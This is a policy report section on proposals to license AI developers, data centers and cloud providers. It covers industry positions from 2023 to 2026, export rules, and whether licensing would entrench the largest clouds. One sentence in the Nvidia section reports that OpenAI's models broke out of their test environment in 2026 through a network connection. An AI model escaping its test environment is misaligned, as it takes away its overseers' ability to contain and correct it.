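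At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman about a heavy-handed system in which the government approved AI in advance. Altman said it would be disastrous. That answer is hard to reconcile with the license he had earlier proposed for a few frontier models. It wasn't a formal retraction, because Cruz's question was loaded and described a broader system. But a license is a form of advance approval, and Altman didn't use the opportunity to defend his proposal.

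### What Smith said in 2025

Smith testified at the same hearing, as did Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, who runs the neocloud CoreWeave, according to the U.S. Senate record. Smith focused on building infrastructure, training workers and getting other countries to adopt American technology, and no longer emphasized a data-center license.

His silence is weaker evidence than Altman's answer. The senators called the hearing to discuss how to win the AI race, and witnesses rarely volunteer proposals that the chairman dislikes. Microsoft may have dropped its 2023 position or just stopped promoting it.

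### Nvidia and the case against a chokepoint

Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone else in this debate. Its chief scientist, William Dally, testified alongside Smith at the September 2023 hearing and disagreed with the premise of licensing data centers. He told senators that no country, "and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development". He said that developers abroad had other chips available and that anyone could copy AI software across borders, so rules would work only if many countries cooperated.

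Dally did accept that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing and certification "when necessary", with lighter requirements for less risky services. That would put the burden on hospitals or banks that use AI, or on the companies that sell them the service, and would mostly not affect Nvidia or the owners of large clusters.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, since limiting who may run large clusters would also limit who may buy its chips. The market only partly supports the argument, because developers can avoid Nvidia's chips but TSMC makes both those chips and almost every leading alternative. Dally was right that one company's refusal to sell wouldn't stop AI development, but that doesn't show that a rule covering every large operator in a country would fail.

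He also called the fear of uncontrollable general AI "science fiction". He argued that a program can do harm only through whatever its output controls, so people should keep a human between the program and what it controls in critical uses. This argument depends on companies doing that, and it is much weaker now that developers connect AI agents directly to computers and networks. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment through such a connection.

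### Google, IBM and Meta

Google, like Microsoft, sells cloud computing and trains its own models, but it took a different position on regulation. The Indian edition of the blueprint quotes a Google white paper that asked governments to "direct sectoral regulators to update existing oversight and enforcement regimes". In June 2023, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred relying on existing agencies, with technical help from a central one, to creating a new department for AI.

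Google and Microsoft have very similar businesses but took different positions on licensing, so business interests alone can't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that Google trains on chips it designs and in data centers it runs, and would have needed both kinds of license for the same work. Microsoft was mostly hosting OpenAI's training, so different companies would have needed the two licenses.

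IBM was the clearest opponent of licensing. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told senators at a closed forum in September 2023, the day after Smith testified, to support open innovation and not to create a licensing regime for AI. IBM wanted to regulate risky uses and hold companies responsible for harm. It sells AI tools to businesses and releases many of its models openly, and it wasn't competing to train the largest models. A license for frontier developers would have had little direct effect on IBM, though it might have hurt the open models that its customers use.

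Meta mostly defended open release. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because it thought developers would stop publishing their models if the law held them responsible for what others did with those models. Meta trains on its own clusters and doesn't sell cloud services on a large scale, so a rule requiring cloud providers to check their customers would hardly have affected it. A rule on data center operators that included private clusters would have covered Meta sites such as Prometheus.

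### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon, which has the largest cloud business, has said less about licensing than Microsoft. Its cloud division commented on the Commerce proposal and raised security issues, according to Friedman. The concern is reasonable, because hackers could steal the identity documents that companies would have to collect. Amazon also has its own reason to object, since it would have to check a vast number of accounts.

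Anthropic, which rents chips from Amazon and others, came closest to supporting the reporting of training runs. In June 2023 it recommended that developers register large runs with the government beforehand, with protections for confidential information. Like OpenAI's leaders, it wanted regulators to know about large-scale training. It asked for this information from developers rather than from the data centers that host the runs.

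A developer has good reasons to prefer reporting directly to the regulator. It can explain its work in its own terms without involving its cloud company, which may also be a competitor. But a dishonest developer could file the same form as an honest one, so the regulator couldn't tell them apart from the forms alone.

### The trade associations in 2024

Several associations representing these companies criticized the Commerce proposal for different reasons, so a revised rule could satisfy some of them and not others.

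The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) welcomed the aim of preventing malicious cyber activity but wrote that the agency's rules "would exceed its rulemaking authority", because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Making the checks cheaper would not answer this objection, but a law passed by Congress could, so it isn't an objection to customer checks as such.

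NetChoice (2024), another association of internet companies, objected to new AI rules in general. It wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce existing laws, and it warned that AI-specific rules would overlap with those laws and lead to arguments over definitions. It also opposed an "AI Regulatory Agency". Because an agency would have to issue data-center licenses, this position rules out licensing more firmly than CCIA's does.

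BSA, which represents business-software companies, was more practical. It asked Commerce to focus on foreign ownership and reduce the cost to cloud providers, according to Friedman. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition took a similar approach by requesting a safe harbor. Both groups were negotiating the terms of a requirement they might have accepted.

An association's comments don't reliably reflect the views of any one member. Amazon, Google and Meta all belonged to CCIA and NetChoice, although their businesses differ greatly. Associations tend to settle on objections that no member minds, and a company can let its association oppose a rule without opposing it under its own name.

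### The fight over the AI Diffusion Rule

Companies had something closer to an operator license to respond to in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule set import caps and granted trusted status to approved operators.

Before the rule was public, Oracle executive Ken Glueck wrote in a blog post that it would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry and would hand much of the world's market to Chinese companies. Oracle was expanding its rented data centers abroad, where the caps would have applied. Nvidia also condemned the rule, saying it would weaken American competitiveness without making anyone safer. Two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council, had urged the government not to rush it out.

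Google told the White House in March 2025 that the AI diffusion rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. When the rule came out, Microsoft president Brad Smith said the company was confident it could meet the security standards. In February 2025 he asked the Trump administration to remove the rule's caps on chip exports, which he said would push friendly countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland toward Chinese suppliers. He still accepted that advanced chips should go into secure, trusted data centers.

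That is probably the closest Microsoft came in 2025 to its old position. It was willing to have the government set standards for data centers and check whether operators met them, but it objected to a limit on how much a compliant operator could sell.

Anthropic supported the rule. In April 2025 it asked the government to keep the country tiers, lower the amount of computing power that buyers in the middle tier could import without a license, and spend more on enforcement. It also described how smugglers had hidden chips, which Nvidia publicly dismissed as tall tales. Anthropic doesn't sell chips or run a cloud business abroad, so the caps would have cost it little revenue, and they might have slowed its Chinese competitors. Its concern about security may also have been sincere. Either motive would explain its support, so its statements don't show which mattered more.

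### The positions side by side

A dash marks a question that the statements above leave open. Dates matter, because several companies may have changed their minds since.

| Company or group | Its business | Developer license | Operator license | Customer checks | Reports of large runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rents out compute, sells models | For, 2023 | For, 2023 | For in sensitive cases, 2023; wanted less data collection, 2024 | Open to reports by developers or operators, 2023 |
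| OpenAI | Builds models, rents compute | For, 2023; against advance approval, 2025 | – | – | Favored tracking compute, 2023 |
| Anthropic | Builds models, rents compute | – | – | – | For, by developers, 2023 |
| Google | Rents out compute, builds models | Preferred existing regulators, 2023 | Against Diffusion Rule burdens, 2025 | – | – |
| Amazon | Rents out compute, builds models | – | – | Raised security issues, 2024 | – |
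| Oracle | Rents out compute | – | Against the Diffusion Rule, 2025 | – | – |
| Meta | Builds models on its own clusters | Against SB 1047, 2024 | – | – | – |
| IBM | Sells AI tools and cloud services | Against, 2023 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Open to licenses for high-risk services, 2023 | Against the Diffusion Rule, 2025 | – | – |
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Smaller infrastructure firms | – | – | Wanted exemptions, 2024 | Wanted to rely on the customer's word, 2024 |
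| CCIA | Technology companies | – | – | Beyond Commerce's authority, 2024 | – |
| NetChoice | Internet companies | Against a new AI agency, 2024 | – | Preferred existing laws, 2024 | – |
| BSA | Business-software companies | – | – | Wanted narrower, cheaper checks, 2024 | – |

Of the companies in the table, only Microsoft clearly supported licensing data center operators. It already ran large data centers and would have needed a license itself. OpenAI proposed licensing only developers, which would have covered its own work but not its cloud supplier's.

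The other entries in that column are objections to the Diffusion Rule, which are weak evidence of what companies think about a license based on safety. A company could dislike caps on exports to Poland and still accept a license requirement for hosting very large training runs in Ohio. Most of these companies have never had to take a position on such a requirement, because no bill that would have created one has come close to passing.

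### Why the tone changed between 2023 and 2025

The change of government is the most obvious explanation. Companies that wanted help with permits, electricity and exports had little reason to ask the Trump administration for a licensing agency. Competition with China also became more urgent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025.

Some of the change came earlier, while Biden was still president. Microsoft objected to the Commerce proposal in April 2024, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that August. By then, companies were responding to drafts with deadlines, forms and penalties, which are much harder to support than the broad idea of a license.

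The cost of waiting for a license also rose sharply. At $2 per chip-hour, a month of delay on 10,000 chips, roughly the size of the cluster behind GPT-4, costs about $14 million in rent. Stargate Abilene is equivalent to roughly 1,019,000 H100s, so a month of delay there would cost about $1.5 billion at the same price. An operator could avoid much of that loss by applying during construction or using the chips for work that needed no license. Even so, a slow regulator threatened these companies much more in 2025 than in 2023.

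In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with Oracle and the investor SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. After that, a rule on data center operators would have affected OpenAI too, rather than mainly Microsoft.

The companies may still have been sincere in 2023. Altman might have thought a license sensible when he expected a few careful American developers to stay well ahead, and less so when he thought a delay could let a Chinese developer overtake them. But the companies' support clearly depended on circumstances, so a legislator who counted on it would have been wise to get the details agreed while it lasted.

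### After the export rule of November 2026

Some companies again called for federal AI rules in the autumn of 2026, but a company can want such rules without supporting licenses for data centers and cloud providers. A developer could, for example, ask Congress for mandatory safety tests, which would also bind its competitors, and still oppose any rule that would let a regulator close the data center it rents.

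The November export rule affects operators more directly, since it requires a license to give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power abroad. ABP Live reported that Nvidia soon warned its customers of legal trouble over Chinese access to its chips. A supplier has to give such a warning to protect itself, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia approves of the rule.

The companies' interests are easier to predict than their statements. Nvidia loses a sale whenever a data center turns away a large Chinese customer. Nscale could lose ByteDance. Microsoft and Amazon could also lose large Chinese customers abroad, but the rule lets them equip data centers in countries such as Malaysia more easily than local rivals can. Judging by its 2025 statements, Anthropic has reason to welcome tighter limits on its Chinese competitors.

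Companies have until January 19, 2027, to send comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The comments should be more revealing than most of the testimony, because operators will have to say which checks they can carry out, which customers they think are large enough to check, and whether they object to needing permission at all.

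## Would licensing entrench the largest cloud providers?

Microsoft expected some people to suspect that its licensing plan would help Microsoft. That suspicion has grown into the main economic objection to licensing operators. The objection is that licensing would make it harder than safety requires for smaller companies to win business from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### The argument and who has made it

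Applied to data centers, the argument has five premises:

1. Many license conditions cost a small operator about as much as a large one, so they take a bigger share of its income.
2. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already meet most of the likely conditions.
3. Developers that need a licensed data center will therefore tend to choose those three.
4. The three will learn about the training plans of developers they compete with.
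5. They will help write the conditions, and will write them to suit themselves.

Critics have mostly argued that licensing developers, rather than cloud providers, would entrench large companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that only a handful of companies would be able to build the best models under licensing. They called the lobbying for licenses regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. They also warned of a "monoculture" in which thousands of apps rely on one model and share its security flaws. They discussed data centers only as a way to enforce licensing, and thought enforcement would take increasingly "draconian" surveillance. Adam Thierer similarly argues in a TIME article, excerpted in R Street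 Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, that licensing could stifle innovation.

A developer could still train a model with any licensed data-center operator, so the effect on competition depends on how many operators qualify for a license.

Narayanan and Kapoor's two complaints are also in tension. If nobody can enforce a license requirement, unlicensed operators will stay in business and the big companies will gain little protection. Both complaints could be partly right if established firms obeyed the law while a few others moved abroad or hid, but the more evasion there is, the less firms gain from holding a license.

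Some critics of concentration support regulation. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that several layers of the AI industry are already highly concentrated, and want the government to set competition rules in advance. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Asad Ramzanali proposes breaking up the three big cloud companies and requiring cloud providers to check their customers. He thinks the checks would not impede legitimate use.

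### Can smaller operators afford a license?

Licensing paperwork would be cheap for any company able to host a frontier training run. CoreWeave grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly cloud revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. At that rate, a $1 million annual compliance program would cost less than 0.02% of its revenue. Very small operators could be exempt, as they would be under Egan and Heim's scheme.

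Security could cost far more. Suppose a license required defenses against the best government hackers, and these cost every operator $100 million a year. An operator whose only cluster has 29,000 H100-class chips earns about $508 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, so security would take 20% of its revenue. At a site the size of Stargate Abilene, the same defenses would take 0.6%. The $100 million is invented, and some security costs rise with the size of the site, but the example shows that a fixed cost would take the largest share of revenue from operators just large enough to need a license.

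Licensing delays are also harder on newcomers. If a regulator takes six months to approve a new data center, Microsoft can serve customers from another that already has approval. A start-up with a single site has no such alternative, and its lender may refuse to finance the chips until the regulator grants the license.

The premise that the big three already meet most conditions is only partly right. Microsoft says it monitors and audits its data centers and trains their staff in security, which covers much of what its own blueprint would require. But Microsoft and Amazon objected to the customer checks proposed in 2024, so they evidently expected those checks to require new work.

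A license could even help a new cloud provider, because a developer can't easily judge whether an unfamiliar operator will protect its model. A government inspection would partly make up for the provider's lack of reputation. The benefit is probably small at the frontier, since Anthropic already trusts Fluidstack and SpaceX without a license. A license might matter more to a bank or hospital group training its first large model, if it covered runs that small.

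### Would developers still have a choice?

Microsoft responded to the fear that developers would have to use the biggest clouds by saying they would have several vendors to choose from. In February 2024 it published its AI Access Principles, a set of voluntary commitments on competition, and named twelve other companies that run cloud data centers. Four are Chinese companies, which American developers would be unlikely to use for frontier training. Several others, such as OVH and Denvr, were small. A developer that needed 29,000 linked chips would have had far fewer options.

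TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing providers and reports that they are taking market share from more established companies. SpaceX started selling cloud services in 2026 and already has about 3% of the market.

The table gives each company's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services, as measured by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group. The figures come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) and TechInsights.

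| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 62% |
| October–December 2025 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| January–March 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| April–June 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| July–September 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

The sums can be off by a point or so because of rounding. CRN gives a combined share of 67% for the second quarter of 2026, but its own figures for the three companies add up to 63%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the combined share rising from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later. The three companies lost that gain in 2026, but this hardly hurt them because the whole market grew by 55% in a year.

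The data on who owns AI chips are less reassuring. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up eight percentage points in less than two years. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the share at about two-thirds, but also showed it rising. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the total.

The two measures can move in opposite directions because they count different things. The chip figures include Meta, which uses most of its chips itself, and end before SpaceX began renting out its clusters. The revenue figures cover storage, databases and other ordinary services as well as AI. They also count Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2% of the market, although Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes it as mainly renting its compute from companies such as Google and Amazon. So some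 of the business that the three seem to have lost to Anthropic still runs on their machines.

Neither figure measures how many operators could host a frontier run and have spare capacity for one, which is what a licensing agency would most need to know. Based on Epoch AI's numbers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than a quarter of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. An operator without a license could therefore stay in business by renting chips to the rest of the market, but it would miss the largest contracts.

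### What the British investigation found

A cloud market can be more concentrated within one country than it is worldwide. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a two-year investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on infrastructure as a service, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds discouraged switching. The CMA also found that Microsoft's terms for running its software on other companies' clouds harmed Amazon and Google. The investigators recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over large technology firms against Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies rejected the findings.

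Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the 2023 American merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The worldwide cloud market scores about 1,360 based on the latest shares. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft each have at least 30% of the market, so they alone would contribute at least 30² + 30² = 1,800.

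The CMA studied ordinary business customers, whose software may depend on dozens of one provider's services. Frontier developers switch more readily. Anthropic uses four families of chips from competing suppliers, and OpenAI, which used to rely on Microsoft, now rents from several companies. The CMA's finding is therefore weak evidence that a license would remove frontier developers' choices. It is more relevant to hospitals or insurers, which a badly drafted license might also cover.

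Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in June 2026 that businesses should be able to switch easily between AI models. Javaid Sofi points out in ProMarket that if businesses can change models but not clouds, Microsoft's Azure profits whichever model they use. A license that made it harder to change clouds would add to this advantage.

### What operators learn about their competitors

In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the agreements gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have, and required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could raise the cost of switching cloud providers and affect other companies'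 access to compute, but they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Cloud companies already learn a lot about their customers' training runs without a license. A supplier that receives an order for 29,000 chips can tell roughly how large the next run will be and when it will start. Billing and maintenance already require most of the records that Heim and colleagues would use.

Some license duties would reveal more about customers than a cloud provider can see in its own records. To catch a training run split into stages, a regulator might make customers declare how much training a model had already received elsewhere. If Anthropic had to give that declaration to Google, Google would learn about training that Anthropic had done on Amazon's machines. Having to declare the final client would cause a similar problem for smaller developers that train models under contract.

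Microsoft promises not to use non-public information from developers' training on Azure to compete with their models. That is the right promise, but it is voluntary. A developer who suspected a breach would have trouble proving that Microsoft's researchers had learned something from the cloud business rather than from public hints or a former employee.

### Who writes the conditions

An established company could keep competitors out through licensing rules that sound like security measures. Requiring operators to own their buildings would exclude many neoclouds, which lease theirs, and requiring applicants to show five years without a serious breach would exclude any company less than five years old. The Center for AI Policy's draft bill had the same weakness because it would have scored applicants partly on their resources and reputation.

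Large companies have reason to help governments define license requirements, since few outsiders know how to secure a cluster of 100,000 chips. Microsoft has offered to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that licensed companies would also gain influence in later debates, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders without expertise.

The big companies don't all want the same rules, though. Google preferred existing regulators, while Microsoft wanted a new one, and a license condition that suited Microsoft could hurt Google, which designs its own chips. Neoclouds and chip companies can also afford lobbyists now. The danger of entrenchment seems greatest in technical standards that only a few engineers read.

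### What happened after privacy and banking rules

The best-studied recent example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Websites could be held responsible for how their technology suppliers handled visitors' data, much as a developer might be held responsible for using an unlicensed data center.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. They reported in *Management Science* that websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for European visitors within a week. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018,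 but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

The law may have discouraged new products for longer. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones.

When fewer firms enter a market after its rules tighten, the rules may not be the main cause. In the United States, more than 2,000 new banks opened between 1990 and 2008, but only seven from 2009 to 2013, when Congress and regulators were tightening the rules after the financial crisis. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, modeled decisions to open banks using data from 1976 to 2013. They estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation,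 because a weak economy and low interest rates made new banks unprofitable.

These studies make the entrenchment argument plausible but don't settle it. The privacy law covered a huge number of small firms, while a frontier license might cover a few dozen operators that each spend billions of dollars. But a license might exclude uncertified suppliers more completely than the privacy law did, because a developer couldn't hide its use of a 29,000-chip cluster the way a website might hide its use of a small supplier.

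### Cloud licenses in China and Malaysia

China already requires a telecommunications license to run a commercial data center or cloud service, and has mostly kept foreign companies from holding one. Amazon and Microsoft therefore work through licensed Chinese partners. Sinnet runs Amazon's Beijing cloud region, another partner runs its Ningxia region, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure service. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell Sinnet equipment in Beijing for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent lead the market. In 2024 China began allowing wholly foreign-owned data-center businesses in a few pilot areas.

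The Chinese license has protected domestic companies very effectively, largely because the government barred foreign ones from holding it. That makes it a misleading guide to the effects of a license open to any operator that passes a security test.

Malaysia's license is much lighter. Since January 2022 cloud providers have needed a class license from the communications regulator, which is close to what this report calls registration. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have since announced investments there worth billions of dollars, and many smaller data-center companies have set up in Johor. There is no obvious sign that the license kept anyone out, but its requirements are too light to show what effect a strict license would have.

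The American export rules are somewhat similar to the Chinese case. The 2025 rule favored companies from the United States and its close partners. The 2026 rule favors companies with an American parent, so Microsoft can now equip a data center in Indonesia more easily than the British company Nscale can.

This advantage depends on where a company is headquartered, so CoreWeave gets it too. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google benefit most because they run far more data centers abroad than American neoclouds do. The Biden and Trump administrations both gave American companies better terms, which suggests that Congress or an agency might do the same in a safety license.

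### Making the duties fit the risk

Lawmakers could base the duties on the size of the training run rather than the size of the provider. A small company that hosted a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to protect it as well as Amazon would, because the model would be just as dangerous if stolen, but the company would need no license to rent out 500 chips. If lawmakers instead exempted small operators altogether, an attacker could rent from one of them.

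Fees are easier to scale to each operator's business. If the regulator needed $50 million a year, it could charge every licensed operator the same percentage of its revenue from covered runs. It could also approve plans for a cluster before construction and do a final inspection when the chips arrived, so that a start-up could borrow against the conditional approval. Deadlines for licensing decisions would help newcomers most, because they have the least other income while they wait.

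None of this removes the fixed cost of strong security. The government could test defenses and publish the designs that pass, so that new operators would not each have to invent their own. Attackers might also learn what to look for from a published design, so the regulator would have to share some details only with license holders.

### Equal treatment and portability

Ramzanali's article in Issues in Science and Technology proposes neutrality rules like those for railroads and telephone lines. Cloud companies would have to serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally. He would use the rules to stop cloud companies from offering discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount, charging fees for moving data out, and copying customers' tools. He notes that such rules often require companies to publish their prices and their policies for refusing service.

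These rules suit standard services better than frontier contracts. A developer that pays in advance for a whole building takes a risk that a monthly customer doesn't, and a ban on commitment discounts could make the building impossible to finance. California's lawmakers dropped a uniform-pricing duty from SB 1047. A regulator could compare waiting times more easily than prices. If Google's own researchers usually got 10,000 chips in two weeks and licensed outside developers waited three months for similar ones, Google would have to explain the difference.

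Portability, the right to move data easily to another provider, would help ordinary customers more than frontier developers. Moving a trillion-parameter model (about 2 terabytes) to another cloud would cost roughly $180 at a typical list price of nine cents a gigabyte. Rewriting training software for different chips is harder, and a law can do little to make that easier.

### Keeping compliance data away from competitors

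A license could make Microsoft's promise enforceable. Operators would keep compliance records in a separate system, log everyone who opened them, and deny access to staff who work on the company's own models. An outside auditor would check the logs, and an operator that misused the records could lose its license.

Such a wall has limits because the head of a cloud business knows who its biggest customers are, and the chief executive supervises both the cloud business and the AI researchers. Keeping the most sensitive information from the operator altogether would protect developers better. They could send their training history and the names of final clients straight to the regulator, which would tell the operator only whether the run could go ahead.

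Ramzanali's preferred remedy goes much further and would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. American law has required similar separations, of railroads from coal mines and of banks from other commerce. A cloud company with no models of its own would have no reason to spy on developers or favor its own researchers. But forced sales are the most disruptive remedy, and they are hard to justify by the license alone, since most of the conflict of interest exists without it.

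### An independent standard-setter

Smith (2023) told senators that Microsoft supported licensing under an independent oversight body. Even a separate body would need people who understand large clusters, most of whom work for the companies it would license. To be independent, it would have to pay well, limit how soon its staff could join a licensed company, and publish draft rules early enough for smaller operators to object.

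Whether licensing favors the largest companies depends as much on the form of the standards as on who writes them. An agency could list approved equipment, which would probably resemble what those companies already own. Or it could require a result, such as a team of hired attackers failing to copy a model's weights in 30 days. A neocloud with a newer, simpler network might pass that test more cheaply than an old cloud company. Attack tests are expensive and never prove that a system is safe, so most agencies would use both equipment lists and tests.

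### A public alternative

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have advantages in data, talent and routes to customers that even Oracle and CoreWeave lack. Its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that public research institutions own and operate data centers to support AI research outside the "bigger is better" approach, as well as other science.

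Renting 29,000 H100-class chips for such a center would cost about $508 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The center could host three or four training runs of 10^26 FLOP annually, or a great many smaller projects. This would be valuable to universities, but the center's capacity would equal only about 0.2% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, far too little to hold down prices for OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute's version isn't intended to do that, since it isn't meant for training ever-larger models.

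A public cluster would be most useful as a fallback for a licensed developer that every private operator had refused. The regulator could also use it to try out security tests and learn what they cost. Because the government would then be running data centers as well as licensing them, an agency separate from the regulator should operate the cluster under the same conditions as private operators.

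### How entrenchment would show up in the data

A rise in the big companies' share after a license took effect wouldn't be enough to show that the license caused it, because the market could consolidate without one. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newer cloud companies would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

A better test is to compare the three companies' share of capacity for licensed training with their share of other AI computing. Suppose the first rises from 50% to 62% in three years, while the second rises from 50% to 55%. Licensing may then account for about 7 of the 12 points. This could still overstate the effect, because a neocloud that failed to get a license would move its chips to unlicensed work and lower the three companies' share there. The regulator should therefore also check whether the three companies'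 share of all AI computing has grown.

Prices would help distinguish entrenchment from better service. If licensed chip-hours cost 3% more than similar unlicensed ones, and compliance costs 2%, there is little to worry about. A lasting gap of 20% would suggest that license holders faced too little competition. Other warning signs would be clusters that stopped growing just below the threshold and neoclouds that waited much longer than Amazon for approval of similar applications.

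The strongest evidence against entrenchment would be new operators getting licenses and then winning large developers as customers from the three biggest clouds. The regulator could make this easier to check by publishing the date of each application, the decision and the approved capacity. It would need to start collecting data on prices and market shares at least a year before the law took effect, and it should continue for several years afterward, because the rise in concentration after Europe's privacy law mostly faded within months.
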